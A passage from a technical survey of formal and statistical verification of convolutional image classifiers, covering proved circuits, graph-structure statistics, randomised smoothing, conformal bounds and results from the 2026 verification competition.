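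The condition on joint values is restrictive. The three-pixel network fails it because h1 and h2 can each be 1, but never at the same time. A network with two hidden layers fails it whenever a neuron in the second layer varies, because the values in the first layer determine that neuron's value. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to apply to the networks in the experiments, although the greedy search may still find small circuits in them.

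To find a cardinally minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues instead collect many "blocking sets", which are sets of components whose joint removal breaks faithfulness. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. For example, if removing component a breaks faithfulness, and so does removing b and c together, every faithful circuit must contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues then compute the smallest set of components that overlaps all the blocking sets they collected. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the set is itself faithful, it is a cardinally minimal circuit. In tests on 50 images of digits, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, some of the greedy circuits were the same size as this lower bound.

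### Sampled and proved circuits compared

The experiments used four small networks. The one for MNIST (handwritten digits) is fully connected, and each of its 34 neurons, including the outputs, is a component. The others are CNNs whose components are filters: 72 in a residual network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 48 in a classifier for GTSRB (German road signs), and 8 in a network for TaxiNet (simulated runway images). Each circuit had to work for three images, all from the same class for the classifiers.

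Both methods used the greedy search with zero patching. The sampling version compared the circuit with the network only on the three images, while the proving version compared them across a box around each image. Hadad and colleagues then used the verifier to test whether the circuits from the sampling version were robust on the same boxes.

| Network | Sampled: robust | Sampled: size | Sampled: seconds | Proved: robust | Proved: size | Proved: seconds |
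|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.23 | 100% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.31 | 100% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.11 | 100% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 | 100% | 6.8 | 180 |

The 100% follows from the method, which removes a component only after a proof. The more informative result is that a few extra components are enough to reach it. The sampled circuits might have done better if the search had also tried slightly altered copies of the three images, so the comparison shows that three images establish little, but not how well sampling can do.

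The proofs took a very long time for such small networks. On CIFAR-10, the search took almost 13,000 times as long as sampling, or about 41 seconds per filter. Each query had a limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound, so some filters may have stayed in the circuit only because the verifier ran out of time.

The results depend heavily on the size of the box. On MNIST, the proved circuits averaged 14.5 of the 34 neurons when each pixel could change by up to 0.005, and 28.8 when it could change by up to 0.05. None of the sampled circuits were robust on the larger box.

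A classifier's circuit can also satisfy the property and still predict the wrong class. The property limits only the score of the correct class, which can differ by up to 2 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and by up to 5 on GTSRB. In a separate test on MNIST, Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. With that requirement, sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and 73% of them were robust, while proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

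Many circuits found with fixed patches also failed the test for patching robustness. With zero patching, 58.0% were robust on MNIST, 57.1% on TaxiNet, 46.4% on CIFAR-10 and 38.0% on GTSRB. With mean patching, 33.3% were robust on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures leave out the 31% of cases in which the check ran out of time. The proved circuits on CIFAR-10 kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, nearly the whole network. On MNIST, however, the proved circuits were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 and 19.2 for the two fixed patches.

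In one run of the minimality experiment, the search removed every component. Every value in the patched copy then came from a nearby image, which was evidently enough to reproduce the output within the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues left this run out of their results.

### Circuits that survive a change of images

A circuit can be faithful around three images and still depend on which three the researcher picked. Anani and colleagues address this problem with a statistical guarantee. Their method deletes each image in the set with probability p, runs an existing search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A channel enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it with a probability above a threshold τ, which the program estimates from the repeated runs. The decision then stays the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of images, where r is

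log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With their usual settings for vision, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one image, with 99.9% confidence. The method treats the network as a black box and needs no verifier, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to a 101-layer residual network. The method took about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and recognised 95% of the images of their class. Ordinary circuits kept 70% and recognised 83%, and the full network recognised 78%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard for such networks, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time.

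A circuit that succeeds where the network nearly always fails doesn't accurately describe what the network does. The test also contains only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always predicted "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Such a bias may account for part of the improvement. The stability guarantee doesn't depend on these scores, but it doesn't establish that the circuit agrees with the network.

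### Statistics of the whole graph

Unlike a circuit, which describes one trained network, graph statistics mostly describe architectures, and researchers can calculate them before training. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You et al., 2020) introduced the relational graph for this purpose. Each node stands for a group of channels that serves as both input and output of a layer, and each layer is one round in which connected nodes exchange values. If nodes 1 and 3 have no edge between them, no layer has weights connecting their channels. A relational graph therefore shows which channels can influence each other within a layer, rather than the order of operations that a computational graph shows.

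"Graph Structure of Neural Networks" (You et al.) found that accuracy varies roughly smoothly with two graph statistics. The clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbours are also connected to each other, and the average path length is the mean number of steps between two nodes. Networks with both values in a certain range, the "sweet spot", were significantly more accurate.

#### Entropy, curvature and attacks

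Waqas, Rasool and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Robustness of Neural Networks through Graph Measures*, asked whether such statistics also predict accuracy on adversarial images. They generated 81 random graphs, turned them into 187 networks, trained these and attacked them. They concentrated on two measures from network science:

- Topological entropy is the logarithm of the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes connect.
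- Ollivier–Ricci curvature compares the distance between two nodes with the distance between their neighbourhoods. It is positive inside a dense cluster and tends to be negative on an edge that forms the only bridge between two clusters.

Networks with high values of both tended to be among the most accurate under strong attacks, but the differences were sometimes tiny. Among the 53 fully connected networks, the best and worst differed in accuracy by 1.68 percentage points at the strongest setting of one attack.

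In a later, larger study, *Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks*, Waqas, Farooq and colleagues (2022) built several kinds of network from 54 graphs and calculated the correlation between entropy and accuracy. For 18-layer residual networks on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.73 on clean images. It was 0.69 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in many small steps, and 0.85 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. For 8-layer CNNs, the correlations under these attacks were 0.39 and 0.40 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and weren't statistically significant on CIFAR-10. Waqas and colleagues conclude that the relationship gets stronger with larger networks and harder tasks.

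The high correlations may mostly show that denser networks do better. Entropy largely measures how many connections a graph has. If every node has d neighbours, the largest eigenvalue is exactly d, and in other graphs it lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours. The curvature values in the 2021 study reach over 1,800, but the curvature of a single edge can't exceed 1, so they appear to be sums over all edges, which also tend to grow with the number of connections.

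High-entropy networks were also more accurate on clean images, so they started from a higher accuracy before any attack. The ImageNet networks differed little from one another under PGD, with an average accuracy of 22.8% and a spread of 1.4 points. The type of network mattered far more. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the average accuracy of the CNNs from 84.2% to 8.1%, while fully connected networks built from the same graphs dropped from 66.3% to 33.6%.

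The theoretical motivation is also loose. In network science, robustness is the rate at which a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance, and theorems connect this rate to entropy. But a feed-forward classifier runs once and has no normal state to return to.

#### Other tests

*Correlation Analysis between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks* (2021), one of the earliest studies of graph structure and adversarial robustness, also examined sparse networks built from random graphs. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a much larger experiment that trained a network on MNIST from each of 10,000 random graphs and used regression models to predict test accuracy from graph properties. It reports that the variance of some properties across a graph correlates with accuracy or robustness.

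Changing a network's depth can reverse such a pattern. *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (Arya and Lee, 2025) studied fully connected-style networks on CIFAR-10 whose relational graphs had 128 nodes, divided into up to eight densely connected communities. These communities improved accuracy in networks of moderate depth but reduced it in networks with eight layers.

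In *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues (2024) calculate a form of curvature for a trained network on a particular input. They use it to find bottleneck edges, which carry much of the data to the output. On MNIST, these edges were more common for inputs on which the network was less robust.

#### A correlation says nothing certain about one network

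The three-pixel network satisfies y ≤ 1.2 with filter weights (1, −1) but not with (2, −2). Both versions have the same graph, so they have the same entropy, clustering coefficient and path length. Therefore, no threshold on any statistic of the architecture can separate the safe version from the unsafe one.

A statistic that uses the trained weights, like the one from Tan and colleagues, could distinguish the two. But a correlation across inputs doesn't prove a property, because it allows exceptions. These correlations are also based on accuracy under particular attacks, which is weaker evidence than verification because those attacks can miss counterexamples.

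### From a suggestion to a proof

Graph analysis is more useful for deciding what to verify. An engineer could use entropy to choose ten architectures out of a thousand, train those ten, and run a verifier on each. A poor choice wastes some training time but doesn't invalidate the proofs. An engineer short on time could also start with the inputs that have the most bottleneck edges, where a counterexample may be easier to find.

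Circuits can suggest more specific questions, such as whether a network needs a wrist in the picture to recognise a watch. In the network that Anani and colleagues studied, the ordinary circuit for "digital watch" includes neurons that respond to hands and wrists. Nobody can write a formula for "contains a wrist", but on a small enough network a verifier could let those neurons take any value in their normal range and check whether the prediction for a given photograph changes. A proof would rule out any dependence on them for that photograph, and a counterexample would give the values that change the prediction. Calling them "wrist" neurons would still rest on people looking at the images that activate them.

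A proved circuit can also be used to prove a property of the full network. On the box of radius 0.05 around (0.9, 0.5, 0.6), the circuit outputs at most 0.5 and matches the network exactly, so the network also outputs at most 0.5. If the circuit matched only to within a tolerance of δ, the bound would be 0.5 + δ. This rarely saves work, because proving the match requires the joined graph, which is larger than the network. A reduced network that is sound by construction is a better choice for speed.

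A faithful circuit may still be hard to understand. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 left out only about six of 72 filters, and listing the rest explains very little. Hadad and colleagues examined one filter that appears only in the proved circuit for a photograph of a bird. It responds strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the perturbation lies, and they suggest that it may stabilise the circuit there. This interpretation is plausible, but it covers one filter on one image, and the proof doesn't confirm it. Much larger networks remain only partly understood after years of study. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports progress on parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, but concludes that understanding the network at a larger scale needs more work.

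Faithfulness also isn't evidence of safety. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a circuit that matches it exactly makes the same mistake. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of a model, when it captures only part of the computation. In the three-pixel network, the circuit for the box around (0.9, 0.5, 0.6) leaves out h2, which produces the entire output at (1, 1, 0).

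## Statistical guarantees from sampling

When a CNN is too large to verify, an engineer can still run it on many inputs and draw a weaker conclusion. Sampling can produce a counterexample or put an upper bound on how often a property fails. It can also support a guarantee over a whole region of inputs, but only for a modified version of the network. Most of these methods treat the network as a black box, so they work on networks far too large for exact verifiers.

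### Searching for a counterexample

Falsification means looking for a counterexample without trying to prove anything. The usual method is projected gradient descent. It calculates how the output changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step towards a violation, and returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

The property y ≤ 0.9 is false for the three-pixel network. Starting from the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), the search raises x1 and lowers x2 until it reaches (1, 0, 0.5), where y is 1. Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.7), both ReLUs output 0 and small changes to the pixels have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. One random strip in six gets brighter from left to right, so a single search can fail even on a network this small.

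Restarting from other points helps, but a failed search still doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark whose proposers ran this search with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts per image. They discarded the images for which it found a counterexample and those that a simple bound could verify. They then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network and entered them in the competition as open questions.

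### Random samples without a violation

Random testing supports a conclusion even when it finds nothing. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and each has probability p of violating the property. The chance of seeing no violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p is greater than ln(1/β)/n, this chance is less than β. A tester who sees no violation can therefore state, with confidence 1 − β, that

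p ≤ ln(1/β)/n.

For n = 10,000 and β = 0.001, the limit is 6.91/10,000, or about 0.07%. The confidence describes the procedure, so whatever the true p is, at most one such test in a thousand leads to a false statement. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

The bound allows rare violations. About 0.015% of random strips violate y ≤ 0.99, so a test of 10,000 samples has a roughly 22% chance of finding no violation. The tester would then correctly state that at most 0.07% of strips are violations, although (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 6.9 billion samples without a violation.

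The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If every pixel is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, half of all strips violate y ≤ 0.99, and an attacker can choose a violating strip every time.

When an image has many pixels, random changes are much weaker than an attack. Suppose a score adds up 10,000 pixel values, each of which can change by up to ε. An attacker can lower the score by 10,000ε by darkening every pixel by ε. Independent random changes mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by around 58ε.

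### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a more stable one, g. It adds Gaussian noise δ, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to predict:

g(x) = arg max_c P(f(x + δ) = c).

Let p_a be the probability of the most likely class and p_b that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g predicts the same class for every x′ with

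‖x′ − x‖₂ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

Here ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The right-hand side is the certified radius.

The theorem works because moving the centre of the noise by a distance r can reduce an event's probability from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). A class whose probability starts above one half therefore stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_a). With σ = 0.5, a class with probability 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.64, and one with probability 0.99 has a radius of 1.16. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also requires a probability above 0.5 for a certificate.

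Computing p_a exactly is impractical for a large network, so a program estimates it by classifying noisy copies of the image. If the vote is too close, the program abstains. Even if it classifies 10,000 copies and all receive the same class, the random-testing bound only gives p_a ≥ 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ.

#### Results on ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so recent methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to predict the noise in an image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that errors in this prediction leave the classifier with images unlike its training images. They search for noise that makes the cleaned image especially hard to classify, then train the classifier on the resulting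 images.

The evaluation used 100 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, where "certified" means with 99.9% confidence for each image.

| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used as it is | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Trained on ordinary cleaned images | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Trained on the hard cases | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

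With so few images, each figure could be off by several points. The denoiser has 552 million parameters, and the classifier, a transformer, has 87 million. The theorem applies equally to a CNN. A 110-layer residual CNN had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

These radii are smaller than they may look. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of a brightness level. A change of the same length could instead alter a single value by 0.5.

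The guarantee applies to g but not to f. The original network f could misclassify the exact photograph x and still classify nearly all noisy copies of it correctly, in which case g would have a large radius around x despite f's error there. To benefit from the guarantee, an engineer has to deploy g, which means running the denoiser and the classifier many times for each prediction.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the original method used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. It proposes training a second network to predict the vote, with a one-time calibration to correct the radii. The guarantee then also depends on new images coming from the same distribution as the calibration images.

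### Conformal bounds for large outputs

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so a robustness check on a 720×960 image must cover 691,200 predictions. If a statistical test leaves a 0.1% risk of error for each pixel, adding up these risks bounds the probability of at least one error by about 691. This bound is useless because a probability is never greater than 1.

Conformal inference avoids the sum by giving each run of the network a single score, for instance the largest scaled distance of any output value from a central value. It then works as follows:

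1. Draw m inputs at random from the allowed set and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as the limit.
3. State that a new input from the same distribution stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − ε.

The confidence in this statement is 1 minus the probability of at most m − ℓ successes in m independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. If ℓ = m, the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, as in random testing. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses 8,000 samples and the second-largest score, which gives 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence.

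For the three-pixel network, y can serve as the score. The second-largest value among 8,000 random strips is typically about 0.987. The range from 0 to 0.987 is a valid conformal bound, but it excludes the value of y for the strip (1, 0, 0).

#### Replacing most of the network's output with a surrogate

With millions of output values, a box around the samples becomes very loose. NNV3 therefore trains a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate the large one. It computes the surrogate's output set with star sets and enlarges that set by a conformal bound on the difference between the two networks. This difference is usually much smaller than the outputs, so the final set is tighter than the box.

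Tumlin and colleagues tested this on three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, with changes of up to one brightness level. Each property needed 9,230 calibration samples for 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence. NNV3 classified all three as holding, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. Tumlin and colleagues call this a feasibility demonstration, which seems right because they tested only three of 72 properties.

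When many pixels can change, the surrogate is hard to train and its star sets may not fit in memory. Hashemi and colleagues replace it with a "clipping block". They run the original network on up to 4,000 sample inputs, compress the outputs to fewer dimensions, and form their convex hull. For any new input, the clipping block moves the compressed output to the nearest point of this hull. The clipped outputs always stay within the hull, so the output set is known without any verification, and conformal inference is needed only to bound the error from compressing and clipping.

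| Images | Size | Parameters | Samples | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 512×512 | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 304×304 | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 720×960 | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 1024×2048 | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The Cityscapes test used a plain box instead of the clipping block. Running time depends mainly on the number of samples and the network's speed, and very little on how many pixels can change.

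In one set of experiments, a "darkening adversary" reduces the brightness of selected pixels. The guarantee covers darkening drawn at random from the allowed range, while a real adversary would look for the worst case. A pixel that the method labels "robust" could still change class on the fraction of inputs that the guarantee does not cover.

### Branch and bound on a probability

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) also uses branch and bound, but to check whether a network satisfies a property with probability at least η when its input follows a given distribution. Like the exact verifiers described earlier, it splits on the signs of ReLU inputs. For each case, it uses linear bounds to calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that the input falls in that case and satisfies the property. Since the cases don't overlap, it can add up these limits to bound the overall probability.

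Suppose the question is whether y ≤ 0.9 holds for at least 95% of uniformly random strips:

1. Without a split, the CROWN bound y ≤ (x1 − x3 + 2)/2 guarantees the property only when x1 − x3 ≤ −0.2. This gives a lower limit of 32%.
2. Splitting on h1 gives lower limits of 48.1% for h1 ≤ 0 and 35.8% for h1 ≥ 0, or 83.9% together.
3. Splitting the second case on h2 makes the network linear there and raises that case's share to 49.0%. The total is now 97.2%, so the answer is yes.

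The true probability is 98.6%, but the method can stop before finding it. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks if the program calculates each case's probability exactly.

The experiments compared BaB-prob with PROVEN, which uses linear bounds without splitting, and PV, which splits the input region. The inputs were images or sensor readings with Gaussian noise, the threshold was 95%, and each problem had a time limit of 120 seconds. The table shows the share of problems each method decided. For BaB-prob, it shows the version that did better on CNNs.

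| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 convolutions, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions, 16 channels | 17% | 0% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, medium residual networks | 49% | 7% | 57% |
| Collins Aerospace bearing CNNs | 92% | 94% | 97% |

On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, PV decided 92% and BaB-prob 48%. Splitting the inputs again works better when there are few of them.

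In these experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each case's probability from 100,000 random samples, because exact calculation takes too long in high dimensions. The answers are statistical, though nearly all have confidence above 99.99%. This weakens the case for the method, because running the network itself on 100,000 random inputs would estimate the whole probability to within 0.7 percentage points at the same confidence. That is precise enough unless the true value is very close to 95%. Wang and Tsiotras also used a sampling tool's answers as the ground truth in a check on tiny networks. Branching has a clearer advantage when a program can calculate the probabilities exactly.

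### SobolBox and the word "unsat"

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 verification competition, reports a sampling result as if it were a proof. It spreads sample points evenly over the input box using a Sobol sequence, then runs a local search for even lower and higher outputs. It treats the lowest and highest outputs it finds as the bounds of the network's output range and answers "unsat", meaning that the property holds, if that range contains no violation. The tool's description calls this answer "high-confidence but unsound".

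A range found this way always lies inside the true range, but a sound method needs a range that contains the true one. The points of a Sobol sequence also aren't independent random draws, so the ln(1/β)/n bound doesn't apply and "high-confidence" isn't quantified.

Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition under two rules because rounding can make the same counterexample give slightly different outputs on different hardware. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property when the organisers run it, while the other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox under the strict rule and 437 with the tolerance.

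The number of "unsat" answers credited to SobolBox fell by 382 between the two rules, from 1,122 to 740, and the number of errors rose by the same amount. This suggests that, for about a third of the 1,122 answers, another tool had found an input that came within a millionth of violating the property. Those cases are debatable, since the inputs didn't violate the property under the strict rule. But sampling is also least reliable in these cases, because any violating region may be extremely small.

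NNV's entry also included a conformal method, and a reader can't tell from "unsat" alone whether an answer is a proof or a statistical estimate. Tumlin and colleagues state that a conformal "unsat" holds only with the given coverage and confidence, and that the same limitation applies to any analysis with a conformal step.

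## How far verification reaches in deep networks

Sampling works on networks of any size, but only a verifier can prove that a property holds for every input. A verifier's success depends only loosely on the size of the network. In the July 2026 competition in Lisbon, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On a set of seven-layer CNNs trained for robustness, it decided only 38 of 60 instances.

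### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines, and each team could choose from three machines of equal cost. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics card. The other two have fewer cores, but each has a graphics card, one with 16 GB of memory and the other with 24 GB. Ten tools used the 24 GB card.

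Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. The rules cap the total for each benchmark at six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this. Most instances get less than two minutes. Answering faster within the limit earns no extra points.

The organisers score each tool on each benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, then add the percentages. A benchmark with 18 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track contains the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, so the highest possible score is 2,400.

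| Place | Tool | Score | Decided, of 3,373 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 competition, in which α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT took the first three places among seven tools. NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026, but would have come third without its penalties for wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write a new tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It combines known techniques such as bound propagation, star sets and branch and bound.

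α,β-CROWN decided 94% of all instances, but this figure is a poor guide to CNNs. Nearly a third of the instances concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. Its results on seven CNN benchmarks varied much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
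| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| MetaRoom (camera motion) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Aircraft bearings | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Binarised, road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Seven-layer, trained for robustness | not given | 3,072 or 12,288 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. On this benchmark, Vibecheck decided 89.0% of instances, slightly more than the winner's 88.5%. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN led with 80.0% against 79.0%. On VGG16, Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

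Verifiers have made little recent progress on the two residual-network benchmarks. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported up to 131 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 144 on Tiny ImageNet with their clipping method. The small drop since then probably doesn't mean that verifiers have become worse, since the hardware and the choice of images may have differed.

### What a solve rate leaves out

The 80% for CIFAR-100 in the table is a solve rate, the share of selected instances for which a verifier proves or disproves the property. It does not mean that 80% of CIFAR-100 images are safe from small changes. The measure closer to that is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

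The choice of test images matters a lot. For CIFAR-100, the proposers drew 100 random test images for each of two networks and left out those that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. They filtered Tiny ImageNet in a similar way.

Suppose a network misclassifies 400 of 1,000 test images, and CROWN immediately proves 350 of the other 600 robust. The benchmark then uses the remaining 250. If a verifier proves 160 of them and finds counterexamples for 40, its solve rate is 80%, while the network's certified accuracy is (350 + 160)/1,000 = 51%. If all 200 answers had been counterexamples, the solve rate would still be 80%, but the certified accuracy would be 35%.

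The road-sign benchmark comes close to that second case. α,β-CROWN decided 80% of its instances, all by finding counterexamples. Nobody has proved any of the benchmark's robustness properties, although two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German road signs correctly.

The proposer deliberately chose hard instances for the seven-layer CNNs. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each network, he then picked two instances that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN had therefore timed out on 18 of the 60 chosen instances before the competition began, although it failed to decide only 5% of the full 60,000 runs.

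One entrant, SuperSimple, helps separate easy benchmarks from hard ones. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. On a benchmark of CNNs that classify malware, it decided 149 of 150 instances. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it found nearly as many counterexamples as the leading tools but did not prove any properties. This suggests most proofs there require case splitting, although SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and may have been too slow.

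### Why size and depth cause trouble

The most obvious problem is the number of cases. Forty unstable ReLUs can have up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of signs, or about 1.1 trillion. A verifier that bounded a million of them per second would need almost 13 days, and each additional unstable ReLU would double the time. VGG16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs in its convolutional layers, so if 1% were unstable, there would be 135,000.

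Branch and bound avoids checking most combinations only when its bounds are tight enough, and bounds tend to get looser with depth. Suppose the true input of a ReLU in a late layer lies between −0.9 and −0.1, so the ReLU always outputs 0 and needs no approximation. If errors from earlier layers widen the computed range to [−1.3, 0.3], the verifier has to treat the ReLU as unstable. The upper line then allows an output of up to 0.3 × 1.3/1.6 ≈ 0.24 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. This new error widens the ranges in the next layer, which may make more ReLUs look unstable.

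So depth hurts twice, because it adds ReLUs and makes the existing ones look worse.

A benchmark called Relusplitter isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs. It takes an existing network and rewrites it so that more ReLUs are unstable, without changing what the network computes. For example, a ReLU whose input z lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs z. The same value can be written as

z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

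which contains two unstable ReLUs. The property is exactly as true as before, but harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 instances in this benchmark, some of which use the original networks. PyRAT decided 94 and NNV 57.

#### Memory in VGG16

The first layer of VGG16 applies 64 filters to a 224×224-pixel colour image and produces 64 × 224 × 224 = 3,211,264 neurons. A linear bound on one neuron could have a coefficient for each of the 150,528 input values. At 4 bytes per coefficient, storing one such bound for every neuron would take about 1.9 terabytes, roughly 80 times the memory of the graphics card that most teams used.

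Nearly all of these coefficients are zero. A 3×3 filter on three channels reads only 27 input values, so the non-zero coefficients fit in about 0.35 GB. (A verifier doesn't even need to store those, since intervals are exact in the first layer.) But the region of the image that affects a neuron, called its receptive field, grows with every convolution and every pooling step:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Input values per neuron, at most | Memory for one bound per neuron, at most |
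|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,211,264 | 27 | 0.35 GB |
| 4th | 1,605,632 | 588 | 3.8 GB |
| 7th | 802,816 | 4,800 | 15 GB |
| 10th | 401,408 | 25,392 | 41 GB |
| 13th | 100,352 | 115,248 | 46 GB |

By the last convolution, a neuron can depend on three quarters of the image, so the advantage over a fully connected layer has almost disappeared. There are fewer neurons by then, but the reduction is too small to compensate. A verifier can bound the neurons in small batches to fit the computation in memory, but this takes longer.

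Memory was also the main obstacle to verifying the very deep residual networks that Duong and colleagues split into parts, even though those networks had fewer than a million weights.

### One changed pixel or all of them

The limited reach of some input changes helps explain how four tools proved most or all of the VGG16 properties despite these numbers. The properties range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all 150,528 input values. A single-pixel change affects only 3×3 positions in each first-layer feature map, or 576 of 3.2 million neurons, and 5×5 positions in the second layer, or 1,600 neurons. All other neurons in these layers keep constant values, which the verifier can compute by running the network once. The change eventually spreads to the whole image, but by then each neuron's value may vary so little that few ReLU inputs can change sign.

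The three-pixel network behaves the same way. If every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, both ReLUs are unstable. If we start from the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and change only x3, by up to 0.1, then h1 stays at 0.5 and h2 lies between −0.3 and −0.1. Both ReLUs are then stable, so the first bound is exact.

The size of the changes matters as much as the number of values that can change. In MetaRoom, up to 5,376 pixel values change at once, but the camera moves by only a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of 100 instances. For VGG16, the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes. The 18 proofs for VGG16 show that a verifier can process a network of this size, but they don't establish that the network withstands changes large enough to be a practical concern.

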